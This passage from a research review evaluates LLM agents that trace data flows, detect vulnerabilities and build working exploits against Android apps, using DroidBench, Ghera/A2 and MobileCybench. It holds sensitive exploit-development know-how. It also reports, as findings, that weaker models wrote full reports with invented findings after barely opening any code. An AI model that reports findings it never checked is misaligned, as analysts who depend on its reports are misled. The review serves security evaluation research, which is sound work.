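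FlowDroid is a widely used static analyser for this job. It relies on lists of sources and sinks and on a hand-built model of how Android starts an app's components and calls their code. If an app does something that the model doesn't cover, FlowDroid can lose the trail. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Android Taint Analysis*, from August 2026, gives the work to an agent with no such lists or model:

1. Jadx decompiles the APK, and Ghidra loads any native libraries.
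2. A tool server connects each program to the language model through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for letting models call other software. The model can ask for a method by name, for the places that refer to it or for the classes related to it.
3. The model requests some code, forms a guess about where the data goes and requests more code to check.
4. It writes every complete path from source to sink into a structured report.
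5. The whole analysis runs several times, and a majority vote decides which paths to keep.

The main test used DroidBench, a set of 190 small test apps with known answers. FlowDroid had a precision of 0.83 but a recall of only 0.42, so most of what it reported was real but it missed more than half the leaks. Gemini 3 Flash had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.95. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that can run on a company's own hardware, had 0.87 and 0.89. The F1 scores for selected kinds of app show where the differences come from:

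| Kind of test app | FlowDroid | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Data passes between components | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Reflection | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Native code | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Implicit flows | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| Threads | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Code loaded while the app runs | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In an implicit flow, the app reveals a secret through its behaviour without copying it. For instance, it might send one message if the first digit of a password is 7 and another if not. Tracing this kind of flow takes more reasoning than tracing a copied value, and the stronger model did better at it than the weaker one.

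The agent's advantage on data that passes between components is the most relevant to attack surfaces, since intents are also how a malicious app can reach another app. However, the comparison favors the models because FlowDroid ran with its default settings, even though researchers have built extensions for this problem, such as IccTA. The study also left out DroidBench's tests of communication between apps because neither method supported them. Those tests would have been the closest match to an attack by a malicious app on the same phone.

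The models may also have seen the answers in training. DroidBench dates from 2014 and is publicly available, and the study doesn't report checking whether it was in the models' training data. Queyrut and colleagues tried to avoid this by using only projects created since August 2025. The DroidBench test also covers 190 apps in 19 categories, so many category scores depend on very few apps.

The researchers therefore ran Gemini 3 Flash on five real apps picked at random from those published on Google Play in the last five years. To make the comparison fairer, they gave FlowDroid every source and sink that the model had identified. The agent reported 17 paths that FlowDroid had not, and two experts who reverse-engineered the apps by hand judged 16 of them to be real. In one app, the code looked up the source by reflection, so FlowDroid couldn't begin the trace.

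This is good evidence that a model can follow data through real decompiled apps, but the agent's recall is unknown because nobody knows how many paths the five apps contain. Its overall precision is also unknown because the experts checked only the 17 extra paths. The agent missed several paths that FlowDroid reported, which suggests that analysts should use both. A real path isn't necessarily a vulnerability, because the app may check the data properly along the way or have a good reason to send it.

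Gemini 3 Flash was built for speed and low cost, and Google has released newer models since. Current agents would probably do at least as well, but no study appears to have repeated the comparison with them.

### What a majority vote keeps and drops

The study used three runs for Gemini on DroidBench and five for Qwen and for the real apps. With N runs, a path needs at least ⌊N/2⌋ + 1 votes, which is 2 out of 3 or 3 out of 5. If each run independently finds a path with probability p, the chance of keeping it over five runs is:

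10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the chances of getting exactly three, four and five votes. For a path that the model finds in 70% of runs, they are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which add up to the 84% in the earlier example. For one that it finds in 40% of runs, they add up to about 32%. The same calculation works for other numbers of runs:

| Share of runs that report the path | Kept with 3 runs | Kept with 5 runs | Kept with 15 runs |
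|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 95% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 21% |
| 20% | 10% | 6% | 0.4% |

As with severity scores, voting removes occasional errors but keeps consistent ones. It also drops real paths that are hard to find. In the five real apps, the one invented path among the 17 must have appeared in at least three of the five runs, and the experts found other real paths that had appeared in fewer than three.

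*Towards LLM-Enhanced Android Taint Analysis* suggests that more runs might recover those missing paths. Under a majority rule, more runs would help only with paths that the model finds more than half the time. A path that it finds in 40% of runs would become less likely to be kept as runs are added. A lower threshold would work better. If the analysis kept every path found in at least one of five runs, it would have a 92% chance of keeping that path, but also a 67% chance of keeping an invented path that appears in 20% of runs.

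An agent that ranks paths doesn't need a cut-off. It could keep every path and use the number of votes to help order them, so that an analyst with time to spare could still reach the rarely found ones. The study didn't try this. Votes measure only how reliably a model finds a path, so a serious flaw that is hard to spot would end up near the bottom unless the agent also considered severity.

### Newer models on native code

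Better models may be closing much of the gap between reading decompiled code and reading the original. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two small native programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study. The models used the reverse-engineering tool IDA Pro through a tool server, and another model graded their written explanations out of seven. The ten best human analysts averaged 6.7 on the first program and 5.5 on the second. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 6.8 and 6.0, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 6.6 and 6.0, and Kimi K3, an open model, scored 6.6 and 6.2. These three models took about 11 minutes per program, while the best human analysts took 75 minutes on the first and 47 on the second.

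Doria and colleagues then changed the tool to return the original source code instead of decompiled code. Across all nine models, the average score rose by 0.80 on the first program and 0.58 on the second. They found no significant change for the three models they class as frontier (GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), but this is weak evidence that source code doesn't help those models. Their estimated gain on the first program was 1.07 points, larger than the open models' 0.67, but with only five runs per model it was too uncertain to rule out chance. GPT-5.5 Pro also had almost no room to improve. Still, MobileCybench found only a small gap between APK-only and source-visible results on Android apps, which suggests that access to source code makes little difference.

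The weaker models failed in a way that would be easy to miss. In 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, all by open models, the model made no more than two useful tool calls but still produced a full report with invented findings. Anyone who relies on an agent's ranking should therefore check the log of what it opened as well as its explanation. Having to fetch code with tools was part of the problem. The score of Gemma 4, a small open model, rose from 3.2 to 6.8 on the first program when all the decompiled code was in the prompt.

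That solution is limited by how much text a model can read at once. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs and found that, for between 1.9% and 39.1% of them, depending on the type of program, the decompiled code was too long even for a model that can read a million tokens (roughly, pieces of words). The strong agents jumped around the code and rarely went back to functions they had already seen, while people returned to the same functions repeatedly and renamed things as they went. The agents' approach worked on two small programs but may work less well on an Android app with tens of thousands of methods, where an agent has to decide what to read before it knows what matters.

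## Tests on apps with known vulnerabilities

Researchers use apps with known flaws to test whether models can detect vulnerabilities in addition to reading code. The most informative test of this kind for Android is Wang and Zhou's evaluation of A2 on Ghera, a public set of small apps, each with one labelled flaw.

### The Ghera apps

*Ghera* (Mitra, 2017) introduced the first version of the set, which covered 25 known vulnerabilities. The set has since grown, and most entries now consist of three apps: one with the flaw, a malicious app that exploits it, and a secure version without it. The apps have almost no other functionality, and each entry has fewer than 1,000 lines of developer-written code.

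Ranganath and Mitra (2018), in *Are Free Android App Security Analysis Tools Effective in Detecting Known Vulnerabilities?*, ran 14 free tools on the 42 flaws then in the set. No tool found more than 15, and the 14 together found 30. However, the tools rarely reported a flaw in a secure version.

An early language model had the opposite problem and flagged almost every app as vulnerable. In *LLbezpeky*, Mathews, Brus and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the source code of Ghera apps and asked whether each was vulnerable. It flagged 58 of the 60 vulnerable apps, a recall of 97%, but also 56 of the 59 secure ones. It classified 51% of the apps correctly, compared with the 50% it would have scored by calling every app vulnerable.

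Some of those 56 alarms may have been about other, real flaws, since a secure version lacks only the labelled one. But even when told which flaw to look for, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 34 of the 59. One app accepted a file name from another app but checked that it matched a fixed, harmless name. GPT-4 reported that an attacker could choose the file, apparently because the code resembled a common mistake.

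GPT-4 is far behind current models, so these figures are weak evidence about today's agents, but they show how misleading a test can be if it includes only vulnerable apps. A2's test on Ghera included only the vulnerable versions.

### How A2 checks its own findings

Once A2 has merged the suspected flaws from its language models and any static analysers, three agents try to prove each one:

1. The planner breaks the attack into tasks and states what each one should achieve.
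2. The executor carries out the tasks on the app in an emulator. It has 29 functions to call, which let it press buttons, read logs, run scripts, or build and install a second app to play the attacker.
3. The validator checks each result independently and never accepts the executor's word that a task succeeded.

When a task fails, the planner revises the plan and tries again, for up to 20 rounds. Of the tasks that failed at first, 78% succeeded after feedback from the validator.

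Android flaws vary too much for a single test to cover them all, so the validator designs a new check for each claim. It works out what effect should be visible if the claim is true, then looks for that effect in the code, the screen, the logs or the app's files. In one Ghera app, an encryption key stored in the APK let an attacker forge password-reset tokens. The validator confirmed the key, recomputed the forged token and checked that the app had opened its new-password screen. The validator can't change the app's state, so it can't accidentally cause the effect it is looking for.

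This design's weakness is that a model still determines what counts as proof. In the stronger of the two setups Wang and Zhou tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro did all three jobs, so an error about the flaw could affect both the attack and the check. Zhang and colleagues avoid this in MobileCybench by using executable probes instead of a model.

### Recall and volume

Wang and Zhou ran three static analysers (MobSF, APKHunt and Trueseeing) and four language models on the 60 vulnerable APKs. They then had a model merge the output of all seven. The merged figures below come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which produced the shortest list.

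| Tool | Labelled flaws found (of 60) | Findings reported | Labelled flaws found per 100 findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobSF | 11 (18%) | 5,654 | 0.2 |
| APKHunt | 18 (30%) | 1,405 | 1.3 |
| Trueseeing | 8 (13%) | 978 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40 (67%) | 89 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 (67%) | 92 | 43 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 42 (70%) | 193 | 22 |
| o3 | 43 (72%) | 116 | 37 |
| Merged (A2) | 47 (78%) | 82 | 57 |

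OpenAI's o3 found almost four times as many labelled flaws as MobSF while reporting about a fiftieth as many findings. The three static analysers gave 8,037 warnings and together found 27 labelled flaws. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 together found all 27 and 20 more.

The number of warnings differs partly because A2 skips third-party libraries, whereas the static analysers scanned everything. MobSF raised between 89 and 107 warnings on every app, whatever flaw the app contained, which suggests that most of them concerned code or settings that the apps share. An analyst could probably filter out many of these, but that wouldn't help MobSF find more flaws.

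The recall figures depend on who decides whether a warning matches the labelled flaw. Wang and Zhou judged this by hand, for both their own system and the tools they compared it with. They credited MobSF with 11 of 60 flaws, including none of the seven in Ghera's "system" category. In 2018, Ranganath and Mitra had credited it with 15 of 42, including all four system flaws then in the set. Both MobSF and Ghera have changed since, but the two teams may also have applied different standards. Even so, a stricter standard for MobSF is unlikely to account for a gap as large as the one between its 11 flaws and the 43 found by Wang and Zhou's system.

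The counts by type of flaw show where the models had the biggest advantage. They come from Wang and Zhou's app-by-app results, which in places don't match the text of their paper.

| Type of flaw | Apps | MobSF | APKHunt | o3 | Merged (A2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication between components | 17 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Web content | 12 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Networking | 8 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
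| Storage | 7 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| System | 7 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Cryptography | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Permissions | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

MobSF did as well as o3 on networking flaws. The largest gap was in communication between components, where o3 found 12 of 17 flaws and MobSF found none. This matches the models' advantage on DroidBench.

### Why the efficiency score doesn't measure ranking

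Wang and Zhou combine recall and volume in a score they call detection efficiency:

efficiency = recall × V ÷ number of findings

V, the true number of flaws across all the apps, is unknown, but it is the same for every tool, so it cancels out when we compare two of them. Recall divided by findings is 0.717/116, or 0.00618, for o3 and 0.183/5,654, or 0.0000324, for MobSF. By this measure o3 is about 190 times as efficient as MobSF (3.9 × 48.7), because o3 found 3.9 times as many labelled flaws and MobSF reported 48.7 times as many findings.

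The formula does not reward recall and brevity separately. Recall here is the number of labelled flaws found divided by 60, so the score is the number of labelled flaws per finding, multiplied by a constant. Flaws per finding, shown in the last column of the first table, is a form of precision. A tool whose only finding was correct would score 100 in that column, above A2's 57, despite missing 59 flaws. Gemini 2.5 Flash also beats o3 on this measure, although it found three fewer flaws.

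Like any form of precision, the score also doesn't depend on the order of the warnings. In an app where MobSF found the labelled flaw, the score would be the same whether that flaw came first or last among about 94 warnings.

A ranking score would be hard to get from these apps in any case, because after merging, 43 of the 60 had a single finding and none had more than four. A2's short lists could save an analyst a lot of sorting, which is part of the purpose of ranking, but the test doesn't show whether A2 would put the right finding first in an app with 30 findings.

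### The flaws that A2 missed

The merged list left out 13 labelled flaws. Four involve task affinity, a manifest setting that influences how Android groups screens from different apps. A malicious app can exploit it to show its own screen where the user expects the legitimate one. Three concern web content, and two concern faulty checks of a caller's permissions. The other four are an insecure network connection, an information leak through an open network socket, an unnecessary permission, and a type of broadcast message that lets another app insert data.

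Wang and Zhou suggest that many of these flaws depend on things that are hard to see in the code. Task affinity attacks depend on how Android manages several apps at once, and one of the permission flaws depends on which thread makes the check. To spot the insecure connection, a model has to distinguish checking who issued a server's certificate from checking that the certificate belongs to that server.

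Wang and Zhou write that every tool missed all 13, but their results table lists gpt-oss-120b as finding two of them, the unnecessary permission and one of the faulty permission checks. All four models they tried for the merging step then dropped both. gpt-oss-120b reported far more findings than the other models, so the merging models may have discarded these two as noise.

A2 reported at least one finding in each of the 60 apps, so an analyst would have had no hint that anything was missing in those 13. Without results on the secure versions, it is unclear how often A2 would correctly report that an app has no flaw.

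### How many findings A2 could prove

Human reviewers judged 75 of the 82 merged findings to be real, of which 47 were the labelled flaws and 28 were other flaws in the same apps. Wang and Zhou then tested two setups for the proving stage. The cheaper setup used Gemini 2.5 Pro for planning and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash for the rest. The stronger setup used Gemini 2.5 Pro for everything.

A2 could not test 19 of the 75 real findings. Two were in apps that wouldn't install on the emulator, and 17 needed equipment that A2 lacks, such as a way to intercept network traffic. The success rate therefore depends heavily on the denominator:

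| Confirmed findings as a share of | Cheaper setup | Stronger setup |
|---|---|---|
| All 82 findings | 46 (56%) | 51 (62%) |
| The 75 real findings | 46 (61%) | 51 (68%) |
| The 56 real findings that A2 could test | 46 (82%) | 51 (91%) |
| The 60 labelled flaws | 31 (52%) | 34 (57%) |

Wang and Zhou report the 68% figure. The 91% figure is a better measure of how well the agents build demonstrations when they have the right equipment, and the 57% figure is how often a known flaw ends up with a working demonstration.

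The proving stage raised the share of real findings only slightly, from about 91% of the merged findings to 98% of the confirmed ones (51 of 52). But keeping only confirmed findings would have discarded 24 real ones, 19 of which A2 could not test. Ranking confirmed findings first makes sense, but an analyst shouldn't treat the rest as false. This ranking would also tend to place flaws in network traffic near the bottom, however serious they were.

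The test also included only seven false findings for the agents to reject, though one table caption in the paper gives the number as eight. The cheaper setup rejected all seven, and the stronger setup rejected six. Running A2 on the secure versions would probably have produced many more false findings.

The validator rejected 28 of the executor's 223 claims (12.6%) in the cheaper setup and 11 of 233 (4.7%) in the stronger one. Each claim concerns a single task, so one finding can involve several claims. The percentages are rejection rates, but Wang and Zhou call them hallucination rates and at one point describe them as the errors that remain after validation. The true error rate could be higher or lower, because the validator may have rejected some true claims and accepted some false ones.

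### Cost and long runs

Proving flaws cost more than finding them. Detection with o3 cost between $0.003 and $0.029 per app, and merging with Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $0.26 to $0.61. Proving a finding cost a median of $1.77 in the cheaper setup and $8.94 in the stronger one, which confirmed five more findings. The paper also says that the stronger setup used 82% fewer tokens in the executor and saved a little money, but its reported medians show the opposite, with 350,667 prompt tokens for the stronger setup and 222,733 for the cheaper one.

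The median time per finding was 8 to 9 minutes in both setups, though the longest runs took 63 minutes in the cheaper setup and 41 in the stronger one. When Wang and Zhou used A2 on ordinary apps, the Gemini models sometimes called the same function repeatedly with the same inputs in long runs, especially after about 14 steps. Wang and Zhou suggest stopping the agent when it repeats itself too often.

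Prices and models have changed a lot since 2025, but proving a finding still costs much more than detecting one. That is a reason to rank findings before trying to prove them, since an analyst with a fixed budget could then spend it on the most serious ones. A2 sends every merged finding to the proving stage.

### How much the Ghera results say about real apps

Ghera apps are tiny, and the models seem to have read very little code. Wang and Zhou report an average of 46,100 lines per app, but the detection prompts used only 1,322 to 1,552 tokens per app. At roughly ten tokens per line, that is about 150 lines. The cost figures support this, because sending all 46,100 lines to o3 would have cost around 90 cents per app instead of at most 3 cents. Most of the rest is presumably library code that A2 discarded before detection.

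This means the models mainly had to recognise a flaw in a short piece of code. They didn't have to decide where in a large app to look, which is the early form of ranking and probably harder in practice.

Mathews and colleagues came closer to testing that. In one experiment, GPT-4 started with the manifest and the main screen's code and could request other files. At first it tended to request all of them. When the researchers gave it summaries of the files, it mostly requested none and made mistakes based on the summaries. They also tried their tool on Vuldroid, a teaching app with eight planted flaws. The tool found six and couldn't judge the other two because it never located the relevant code. Current agents are probably much better at this, since the strongest ones navigated native programs efficiently in Doria and colleagues' test.

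Models may also have seen Ghera during training, because it has been public since 2017 and comes with instructions for building and running each exploit. Wang and Zhou removed descriptions of the flaws and replaced app and file names with placeholders. Such clues can change results a lot. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 21 secure apps when Mathews and colleagues left the words "Benign" and "Secure" in the files, and 56 when they took them out. Even with placeholders, a model could still recognise the code itself.

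The incomplete labels also make recall uncertain. A2 found 28 flaws that the Ghera labels don't mention, and nobody has counted all the flaws in the apps. A2's 78% recall therefore covers only the labelled flaws, and its recall on all flaws could differ.

Each model also ran only once per app, so the results don't separate flaws that a model finds reliably from lucky hits. *Grounded or Gamed?*, Semgrep's audit of its own benchmark, suggests that this matters, although the benchmark doesn't cover mobile apps. In that audit, some models' extra detections appeared in only one or two of five runs, while the frontier models found nearly the same flaws every time but had the lowest coverage. With a single run on 60 apps, the gap between o3's 43 flaws and the Gemini models' 40 is too small to tell whether o3 is better.

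These problems affect the exact percentages more than the broad comparison. The models found far more flaws than the static analysers while reporting far less, and memorisation or generous grading seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Other sets of test apps

*Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Android Application Vulnerability Analysis* (Kouliaridis, Karopoulos and Kambourakis, 2024) introduces VulCorpus, a set of 100 samples based on an industry list of the ten main mobile security risks. Ninety are pieces of Java code and ten are libraries with known flaws. Code Llama detected 81 and GPT-4 detected 67. Bearer, a static analyser, detected 29, and MobSFscan, a scanner that uses MobSF's rules, detected 12.

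Every sample in VulCorpus is vulnerable, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100. Half the samples also contain comments about the flaw. The grading also looks inconsistent, because GPT-4 got credit for suggesting a valid fix in 83 of the 90 code samples but for detecting the flaw in only 67. In a later study with more datasets, Kouliaridis, Karopoulos and Kambourakis (2026) found that no model was consistently the best.

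*LLMpatronous* (Yarra, 2025) used Vuldroid to test whether having several models check each other's work would reduce false alarms. Gemini 1.5 Pro received the source code and a list of about 25 types of flaw, including the eight planted ones, and found six of the eight. A chain of open models then reviewed its findings and rejected one vague report that was probably false. The evidence is very weak because it comes from one small app and a single rejected finding. Yarra also reports changing another finding from false in the original results to true "based on plausibility".

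Two studies from 2025 test narrower tasks. *AndroByte* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to find privacy leaks. On several suites of small test apps, the system had a precision of 94% and a recall of 75%, compared with 85% and 72% for FlowDroid. When one source of data fed several leaks, it often counted them as one and missed the rest. As with A2's merging step, a shorter list can hide real flaws.

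*Evaluating Large Language Models in detecting Secrets in Android Apps* (2025) looks at passwords and access keys that developers leave in an app's code. Fixed rules can find a Google key by its standard format, but in one app they missed a key that the developer had written in a simple encoding, which the language model recognised. A model's flexibility helps most in cases like this, where the flaw is familiar and only its appearance has changed.

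There appear to be no published Ghera scores for systems from 2026, so we can't directly measure how much newer models have improved on A2's 47 of 60 (78%), the best result from 2025. Researchers may have less reason to use the set now, because a score that high leaves limited room to tell strong agents apart. Zhang and colleagues built MobileCybench from working apps instead.

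## Tests that run the agent's exploit against a working app

MobileCybench (Zhang et al., September 2026) is the closest published test to a real attack on Android apps. Its 13 apps are all open source, with Google Play downloads ranging from over 10,000 to over 10 million. They include a smart-home controller, a chat app, a course platform and apps for storing notes and files. Any vulnerability an agent exploits is one the developers left by accident, because nobody planted flaws in the apps.

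Zhang and colleagues tested five agents. Three used OpenCode, an open-source program that lets a model run commands and edit files. Their models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and the open model GLM-5.2. The other two used Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent program, with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. Each agent attacked each app from two positions, as a malicious app on the victim's phone and as a remote attacker. From each position, it had only the obfuscated APK in some runs (APK-only) and the app's source code in others (source-visible).

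A configuration is a combination of agent, app, attacker and access level. There were 250 configurations, excluding those that pair a remote attacker with Termux, which has no server to target. The agent in each configuration made two separate attempts, for a total of 500 runs.

### What happens in a run

The agent works in a Linux environment with jadx and other analysis tools, and can control an emulated phone running the app. It can read decompiled code, guess that a component is vulnerable and try the attack immediately. In the code-reading tests described earlier, models mostly had only the code. The agent has two hours to analyse the app and submit one exploit, which is an Android app in the malicious-app setting and a script in the remote-attacker setting.

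After the agent submits its exploit, the test system rebuilds the phone, the server and the app from scratch and runs the exploit without the agent. In the malicious-app setting, a simulated victim logs in first, and then the system installs and launches the agent's app. That app can't use the passwords the agent had during development. In the remote-attacker setting, the exploit runs first and the victim logs in afterwards, so the attack has to leave a lasting effect on the server.

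This replay is a demanding test because an exploit can work on the agent's own copy of the app for reasons that wouldn't hold for a real victim. For example, it may rely on a setting the agent changed earlier.

### Probes

After the exploit runs, the test system checks for damage with probes, small programs that each test one security property. To write them, Zhang and colleagues listed what an attacker in each position should never be able to do to the app. For each item, they worked out what would visibly change if an attacker did it and wrote code to look for that change. This took about 30 hours per app and produced 227 probes for the malicious-app setting and 187 for the remote-attacker setting. Another 81 generic checks, which look for the same kinds of damage in every app, bring the total to 495.

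A probe checks for an effect rather than a particular flaw, so an agent can get credit for a vulnerability that nobody knew about. The probe uses evidence from the app or the server, not the agent's own claims of success.

In the Home Assistant location flaw, for example, an exported receiver let a malicious app fake the owner's arrival. The malicious app needed no runtime permissions, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-54318 Detail* (2026).

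One of the properties Zhang and colleagues had written for Home Assistant was that no other app may set the phone's recorded location. In a source-visible run, GPT-5.5 found and exploited a flaw that let another app do this. After the replay, a probe read the phone's location from the server, and it differed from the value before the attack. No probe referred to the receiver involved, and the flaw was not public at the time.

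The flaw also shows how much a severity rating can depend on one judgement. Its entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, the CVE Program's *Home Assistant* (2026), gives it a CVSS score of 7.1, or "high". The assessors counted the attack as crossing a security boundary, because a weakness in the phone app affects a separate server. If they had decided otherwise and kept their answers to the other seven questions in the formula, the score would have been 6.2, or "medium". Feng and colleagues found that models tend to overrate severity on some of these questions, including this one.

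### Tracing a success to its cause

A triggered probe shows that an exploit did something it shouldn't have been able to do, but not which flaw made it possible. To identify the flaw, Zhang and colleagues replay the same exploit against the original app and a copy in which they have patched a single vulnerability. If the probes trigger on the original but not on the patched copy, the exploit must depend on that vulnerability.

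For the Home Assistant flaw, the patch changes one setting in the manifest so that other apps can no longer call the receiver. GPT-5.5's exploit triggered two probes on the original build and none on the patched one. The developers' own fix was more complicated because some automation tools have a legitimate reason to contact the receiver. The receiver was exported on purpose, so its appearance in the manifest did not prove a mistake, which may be part of why the flaw went unnoticed.

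Zhang and colleagues prepared patches for 24 vulnerabilities. One had been public since 2023, and they discovered the other 23 while building and running the benchmark. Maintainers have so far fixed or acknowledged 12 of those 23.

Of the 124 successful runs, 120 matched at least one of the 24 vulnerabilities, which is good evidence that the probes detected real flaws and not accidental side effects. As a further check, Zhang and colleagues replayed a do-nothing exploit against every app from each attacker position, and no probe triggered in any of the 25 cases.

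None of the generic checks triggered in any of the 80 successful malicious-app runs, so an evaluator who relied on them alone would have concluded that the agents could not attack these apps. An evaluator can score a changed location or a leaked note as a successful attack only if someone has decided beforehand that the particular app should prevent it.

### What a single submission measures

The agents are instructed to triage issues by severity and concentrate on the one with the highest impact. Because they can submit only one exploit, the score partly measures how well they choose which issue to pursue first. An exploit can combine several flaws, but very few did. An agent that finds five suspicious components and pursues a harmless one will usually score nothing, even if the other four are serious.

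This is a weak test of how well an agent chooses what to attack, though, because probes don't measure severity. An agent gets the same credit for any violation, so it could score perfectly by exploiting the least serious flaw in every app. A success shows that the agent's choice was exploitable, but not that it was the best one available.

Failures are harder to interpret than successes. The agent may have picked something that isn't a vulnerability, or picked a real one but failed to build an exploit that works when replayed. The exploit may also have worked, but no probe was set up to detect its effect.

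Gaps in the probes probably explain only a minority of the failures. When Zhang and colleagues replayed their own exploits for the 24 known vulnerabilities, 19 (79%) triggered a probe. Of the five that didn't, one needed a real person to open something, which the replay can't simulate, and four had effects that no probe covered. If the probes caught agents' exploits at the same rate, about 31% of runs would have contained a working exploit, compared with the 24.8% that were counted as successes. The true figure could be higher, because these flaws were already known to Zhang and colleagues and the probes may cover unknown flaws less well.

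Nor does the two-hour limit explain many of them:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Exploit triggered a probe | 124 |
| Exploit ran but triggered nothing | 317 |
| Agent stopped without submitting an exploit | 38 |
| Agent ran out of time | 10 |
| Invalid exploit or a fault in the test system | 11 |

Half of all runs took 37 minutes or less, and the longest run by GPT-5.6 Sol took 63 minutes. The agents mostly stopped early and submitted exploits that had no effect the probes could detect. An analyst relying on them would therefore have received an ineffective exploit far more often than a working one.

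It would be useful to know how many of those 317 exploits the agents judged successful. MobileCybench records each agent's own report of success, but in the malicious-app setting that report only means that the attack launched without an error. A positive report on a failed run is therefore not always a false claim, since the agent may have accurately reported sending a message without detecting that the app ignored it.

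That leaves choosing and building, and indirect evidence suggests that both cause failures. In GitHub's audits of Android apps, the model was better at finding bugs than at judging their severity, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub's AI agent found 24 Android app vulnerabilities* (2026). Building an exploit can fail even when the flaw has already been chosen. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol known flaws in Android's kernel, the core of the operating system, and far more time (a median of 14.3 hours for the successful cases). It still produced verified exploits for only 17 of the 38 flaws it triggered.

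The agents' logs might show how often each kind of failure occurred in MobileCybench, but they aren't public. A modified test could separate the two kinds of failure. Agents could submit a ranked list of suspicious entry points before building anything, and researchers could compare it with the known vulnerabilities. Or each agent could submit its five best exploits in order, and the probes would measure its precision at five. Nobody appears to have published either experiment.

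Zhang and colleagues propose using probes to rank findings. A maintainer with too many reports to read could run the exploit attached to each one and start with the reports whose exploits violate the most important properties, rather than relying on what the reports claim. This would also push real flaws without a working exploit down the list, which is the same problem as ranking A2's confirmed findings first.

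### How often the agents succeeded

The percentages below are trigger rates. A configuration counts as a success if either of the two attempts triggered a probe. The last column pools both attackers and both access levels.

| Agent | Malicious app, APK-only | Malicious app, source-visible | Remote attacker, APK-only | Remote attacker, source-visible | Distinct flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
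| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.8% | 53.8% | 16.7% | 25.0% | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.2% | 46.2% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.2% | 38.5% | 16.7% | 25.0% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.5% | 38.5% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.4% | 30.8% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 6 |
| All agents | 40.0% | 41.5% | 16.7% | 23.3% | 19 |

The best result is from GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited 7 of the 13 apps (53.8%) when attacking as a malicious app with only the obfuscated APK. This is impressive given that the apps are in real use and nearly all the flaws were previously unreported. But the model had two attempts at each app, and 11 of its 26 runs (42%) succeeded. GPT-5.5 also succeeded in 11 of 26 runs, and it scored lower because those successes covered fewer apps.

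Zhang and colleagues compared the agents on the same configurations. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found a statistically significant difference only between the weakest agent, GLM-5.2, and the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's safety filters also interrupted some runs of the two Claude agents, so those agents' scores don't reflect ability alone.

As remote attackers with only the APK, all five agents scored 16.7% because they all broke into the same two of the 12 apps. These were wallabag, which saves web articles to read later, and Audiobookshelf, which plays audiobooks from the user's own server. Remote attacks may be harder because the flaw is often in the server, and the APK contains none of the server's code. The agent can learn from the APK what requests the app sends, but it has to experiment to find out which ones the server wrongly accepts.

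The replay gave remote-attacker exploits some access to the emulated phone, which a real remote attacker would not have. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked all 44 successful remote-attacker runs. Each triggered its probe through a change on the server, so the extra access did not inflate the score.

Three vulnerabilities, two in wallabag and one in Audiobookshelf, accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs. Every agent exploited the wallabag flaw that a remote attacker could use, at both access levels and in all 20 runs. No agent triggered a probe in Conversations, Jerboa or Moe Memos. Those three apps may be more secure, or the agents or the probes may have missed something.

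The Home Assistant location flaw was between these extremes. It was serious, but only 3 of the 20 malicious-app runs against Home Assistant exploited it. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 each did so once in four tries. In another try, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a different flaw, which let other apps start automations that are supposed to run only when the owner scans a physical tag. The remaining 16 runs triggered nothing.

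The 500 runs cost $6,973 in model fees, or about $14 each. That is $56 per successful run and $367 per distinct vulnerability, not counting the labor of writing the probes and checking the findings.

### With and without the source code

MobileCybench tested the same agents on the same apps with and without source code, so it can also show how much an agent loses by working from a decompiled and obfuscated app. The size of that loss depends on what is measured. The costs below are averages of the figures that Zhang and colleagues give for each configuration.

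| Measure | APK-only | Source-visible |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations with at least one success | 36 of 125 (28.8%) | 41 of 125 (32.8%) |
| Individual runs that succeeded | 61 of 250 (24.4%) | 63 of 250 (25.2%) |
| Configurations that succeeded twice | 25 | 22 |
| Distinct vulnerabilities exploited | 12 | 17 |
| Average cost per run | $17.00 | $10.89 |

Individual runs succeeded almost as often without the source code as with it. Agents acting as malicious apps had slightly more successful runs with only the APK (42, against 38 with the source), while agents acting as remote attackers had more with the source (25, against 19 with only the APK). This fits Doria and colleagues' finding that the strongest models explained decompiled native code about as well as the original source.

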